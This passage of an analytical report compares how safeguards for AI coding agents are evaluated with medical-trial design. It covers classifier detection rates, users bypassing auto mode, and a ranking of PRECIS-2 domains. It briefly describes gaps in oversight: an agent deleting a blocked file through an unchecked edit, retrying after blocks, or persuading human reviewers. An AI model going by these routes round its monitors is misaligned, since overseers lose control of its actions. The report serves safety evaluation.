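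Inspection has the largest ratio here, but other defensible inputs change the order. In AmPermBench, the classifier detected only 27 of the 91 dangerous actions it inspected, or 30 per cent. Using that figure instead of 83 per cent gives detection a ratio of 2.8 and lowers the share of harm prevented from 35 to about 13 per cent. This has the advantage of taking both rates from the same study, but the study used deliberately ambiguous requests. AmPermBench also kept its lists of jobs and files in the project folder, where the classifier doesn't check edits. If a company manages its jobs elsewhere, the classifier might inspect 95 per cent of dangerous actions. At the original 83 per cent detection rate, that would raise the share of harm prevented from 35 to 53 per cent.

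The figure of 0.75 may also be out of date. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen otherwise. In the VS Code extension, a user's choice to bypass permissions lasts for only one conversation, while auto mode carries over to the next. Both should keep the classifier on more often, although users can still bypass it.

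The model's main weakness is treating the factors as independent. Their product is exact only if researchers measure each factor among the actions that remain after the previous step. If half of the dangerous actions occur in sessions with the classifier off, the second factor is 0.5 instead of 0.75 and the result falls to about 24 per cent. Inspection and holding are probably linked as well. If the classifier stops an agent from deleting a file, the agent may remove it through an edit that the classifier never checks, so unchecked edits lower both factors.

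The model also counts every dangerous action equally, although one may waste a minute and another a month. It leaves out damage from false blocks and overlap with other safeguards, such as operating-system permissions that would have stopped the action anyway. It also assumes that the safeguard doesn't change how many dangerous actions the agent attempts, which is doubtful for an agent that tries again after each block.

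### Do pragmatic trials in medicine find smaller effects?

Medicine has decades of pragmatic and explanatory trials, but they provide less evidence about which design choices change results most than the popularity of the distinction suggests.

*Influence of Pragmatic Designs on Estimation of Clinical Effects among Randomized Trials* (Weisenfeld and Travison, 2025) compared the effect each trial observed with the effect its investigators had assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. The median ratio of observed to assumed effect was 0.60 in 171 explanatory trials and 0.44 in 200 pragmatic ones, so both kinds tended to find smaller effects than assumed, and the shortfall was somewhat larger in pragmatic trials. The ratios varied widely within each group, with the middle half running from 0.07 to 1.07 for explanatory trials and from 0.06 to 0.89 for pragmatic trials.

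Few of the pragmatic trials had followed an explanatory trial of the same treatment, so the comparison is largely between different treatments. The ratio also depends on the effect investigators assumed when planning, so it would be lower for pragmatic trials if their investigators were more optimistic, even if their treatments worked just as well.

Comparing trials that address the same problem avoids some of this difficulty. Sajobi, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of meta-analytic methods for synthesizing evidence*, used PRECIS-2 to score 31 entries from a review of programmes to prevent childhood obesity. They classed the five with an average score below 3 as explanatory. The pooled effect on body mass index was −0.32 standard deviations in the explanatory group and −0.12 in the pragmatic group, where a negative number means a benefit.

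The data don't support Sajobi and colleagues' claim that the pragmatic effect is significantly smaller. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the explanatory group runs from −0.88 to 0.33 and contains the pragmatic group's entire interval. The five explanatory entries come from only two publications, one of which reports a large effect in the wrong direction. Sajobi and colleagues' preferred model gives an overall effect of −1.01, which is larger than the benefit in any of the 31 entries and so can't be a sensible average of them.

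Sajobi and colleagues are also inconsistent about an earlier analysis of obesity trials by Yoong and colleagues. They first report that it found no difference between more and less pragmatic trials, but later cite it as evidence that explanatory trials find larger effects.

The best test of a single dimension, setting, found no clear difference. In *Intervention effect estimates in randomised controlled trials conducted in primary care*, Dugard, Tavernier and colleagues (2022) examined 76 meta-analyses that each included trials from both general practice and hospitals, so they could compare settings within the same medical question. Across 614 trials, the ratio of the effects in the two settings was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.08), where 1 would mean no difference.

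That result suggests that setting doesn't always matter, though it may still matter in some cases. More than a third of the meta-analyses concerned psychiatry or addiction, and Dugard and colleagues could not adjust for differences in the patients. A hospital trial can also be highly pragmatic if the treatment is meant for hospitals, so the comparison isn't quite the same as the one in PRECIS-2.

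Nobody seems to have shown that any of the nine PRECIS-2 domains predicts how much an effect will shrink. The developers of PRECIS-2 planned to study this in *Making clinical trials more relevant*, which proposed a database of about 200 trials with their scores and effect sizes. *Meta-research on pragmatism of randomized trials*, which describes a later database called PragMeta, still treats the influence of pragmatism on effect sizes as a question for research.

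Unreliable scores make the question hard to answer. If raters' errors are unrelated to the size of the treatment's effect, they weaken any correlation between the two:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The low agreement between raters that Willis and colleagues found makes a real relationship between a domain's scores and effect size easy to miss. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5. With a single rater and a reliability of 0.13, which the 2017 study implies for several domains, the observed correlation would be only 0.18. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 trials at the usual 80 per cent power, but detecting one of 0.18 takes about 240.

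Average scores can't show which domain matters either. *Effect of pragmatic versus explanatory interventions on medication adherence*, a review of programmes that help people take their medicines, gives all nine domains equal weight. Two of the trials it covers average 3.33, but one scored 5 for primary outcome and 1 for organisation, while the other scored 1 for primary outcome and 4 for organisation.

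### Grading the nine domains

No study of agent safeguards has varied all nine dimensions either. The grades below are new judgements about the evidence from the tests in earlier sections. "Measured" means a safeguard performed differently when the dimension changed. "Partly measured" means the evidence comes from a simulation, another kind of safeguard, or agents' behaviour. "Plausible" means the support comes from argument or invented figures.

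| Domain | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | One classifier missed 17% of real overreach but 5.7% of synthetic leaks | Measured |
| Recruitment | Experienced users supervise agents differently from newcomers | Plausible |
| Setting | Permissions changed how agents worked, and people treated browser warnings differently in laboratories and at home | Partly measured |
| Organisation | Estimates of how many reviewers a company would need | Plausible |
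| Flexibility (delivery) | With the same model reviewing requests, attack effects occurred in 3.3% of checks in one product and 81.7% in another | Measured |
| Flexibility (adherence) | People refused fewer dangerous commands in long sessions, and many users bypassed prompts | Measured for confirmation steps, partly for classifiers |
| Follow-up | Examples of harm that appears late | Plausible |
| Primary outcome | The same five blocks prevented five duplicate invoices or none in a simulation | Partly measured |
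| Primary analysis | An invented trial with three different results | Plausible |

Case mix is among the dimensions that matter most, though its importance depends on what a company wants to know. Adherence and outcome may seem to belong beside it, since the three correspond roughly to factors in the four-factor model: detection, whether the safeguard is on, and whether its blocks hold. Between Anthropic's two sets of dangerous actions, the miss rate triples from 5.7 to 17 per cent, while the share caught falls only from 94 to 83 per cent. The tripling matters to a company that wants to know how much damage will get through. If the company only wants to know whether the classifier prevents most dangerous actions, the answer is yes for both sets.

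The case for adherence rests partly on logic, because a classifier that is off prevents nothing. It is uncertain how many dangerous actions happen while it is off, and we can't work that out from the share of sessions with the classifier off.

The case that the primary outcome decides whether a result carries over is weaker. Most of the blocks in the AttriGuard test seem to have held, and a higher block rate probably means less harm in many deployments. But a misleading outcome can cause an especially serious error. Incomplete inspection or poor adherence can reduce a safeguard's benefit to zero, while a count of blocked actions can also hide a safeguard that does more harm than good, as the heart-drug trials showed for another surrogate.

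On current evidence, delivery should rank above outcome. Configuration determines which actions a classifier inspects, and small changes can also affect how it classifies them. The two stages of Anthropic's classifier receive the same prompt except for the final instruction, but adding the second stage greatly changed both error rates. Delivery is also one of the easier differences to remove, because a company can test the product it uses with its own settings.

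Setting is arguably the most important dimension because it can affect every factor in the model. Permissions stop some actions, project folders hide others from the classifier, and people may take more care with their own files. OpenAI's researchers also attributed the largest errors in their simulated deployment mainly to differences in the environment. The simulation underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of about 20.

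But that study measured how often a model misbehaves, not how well a safeguard catches the misbehaviour. A classifier that catches 83 per cent of dangerous actions should still catch 83 per cent if an agent attempts 20 times as many of the same kinds, but 20 times as many will get through. Setting is therefore the most important dimension for a company that wants to predict its number of incidents. It matters less for predicting the share prevented, unless it also changes the kinds of dangerous action, the information available to the safeguard, or how carefully people respond.

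There is less evidence about the remaining domains, but that doesn't prove they matter less. Choosing the wrong primary analysis can double the apparent benefit, as in the invented trial with 10,000 sessions per group, but researchers who have recorded every session can correct that mistake without running another test.

### Classifiers and confirmation steps

The ranking below is for a company that wants to predict what share of harm a safeguard will prevent when users can switch it off. It is based on the strength of the evidence and on how much tests usually differ from deployment. The lower places are little more than guesses. The order changes when a person makes the decision.

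| Place | Action classifier | Confirmation step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eligibility | Flexibility (adherence) |
| 2 | Flexibility (adherence) | Eligibility |
| 3 | Flexibility (delivery) | Flexibility (delivery) |
| 4 | Setting | Setting |
| 5 | Primary outcome | Recruitment |
| 6 | Organisation | Primary outcome |
| 7 | Follow-up | Organisation |
| 8 | Primary analysis | Follow-up |
| 9 | Recruitment | Primary analysis |

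Adherence matters most for a confirmation step because it includes whether users pay attention to the prompts, which the step needs in order to work. The testers' block rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent as prompts accumulated, a reduction by a factor of 3.4. If users bypassed the prompts in a quarter of sessions, and dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, the block rate would fall by a factor of only 1.33. A short test with few prompts could therefore badly overestimate how well the step works over a long working day, even if everyone in the company kept the prompts on.

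Eligibility ranks second because some dangerous actions are harder than others for both people and classifiers to recognise. Delivery matters partly because the vendor or administrator decides how often to interrupt people, which affects their attention. Delivery could rank above eligibility if people stayed much more careful when they saw fewer prompts, but no field trial has tested that.

Recruitment moves up four places because the people in the test are part of the safeguard. Replacing experienced developers with hired testers changes who detects the danger. Who is at the keyboard doesn't affect how a classifier with the same settings classifies a given command and request, so hired testers affect its result mainly through the tasks they set and the requests they write.

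If an administrator locks the safeguard on, adherence drops towards the bottom of the classifier's column. It stays at the top of the column for approval prompts, because people can still approve prompts without reading them.

The two safeguards may also respond differently to a new agent. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from a session before the classifier sees it, so the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action. A person at a confirmation prompt may have read those explanations. If the next model explains its plans more persuasively but proposes the same commands, earlier test results could still be accurate for the classifier but overstate how well people perform.

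Many products combine a classifier with human review. Auto mode, for example, hands decisions back to the user after the classifier has blocked several of the agent's actions as dangerous. Both columns apply to such a product, and a test that ends at the first block leaves out the user's decisions.
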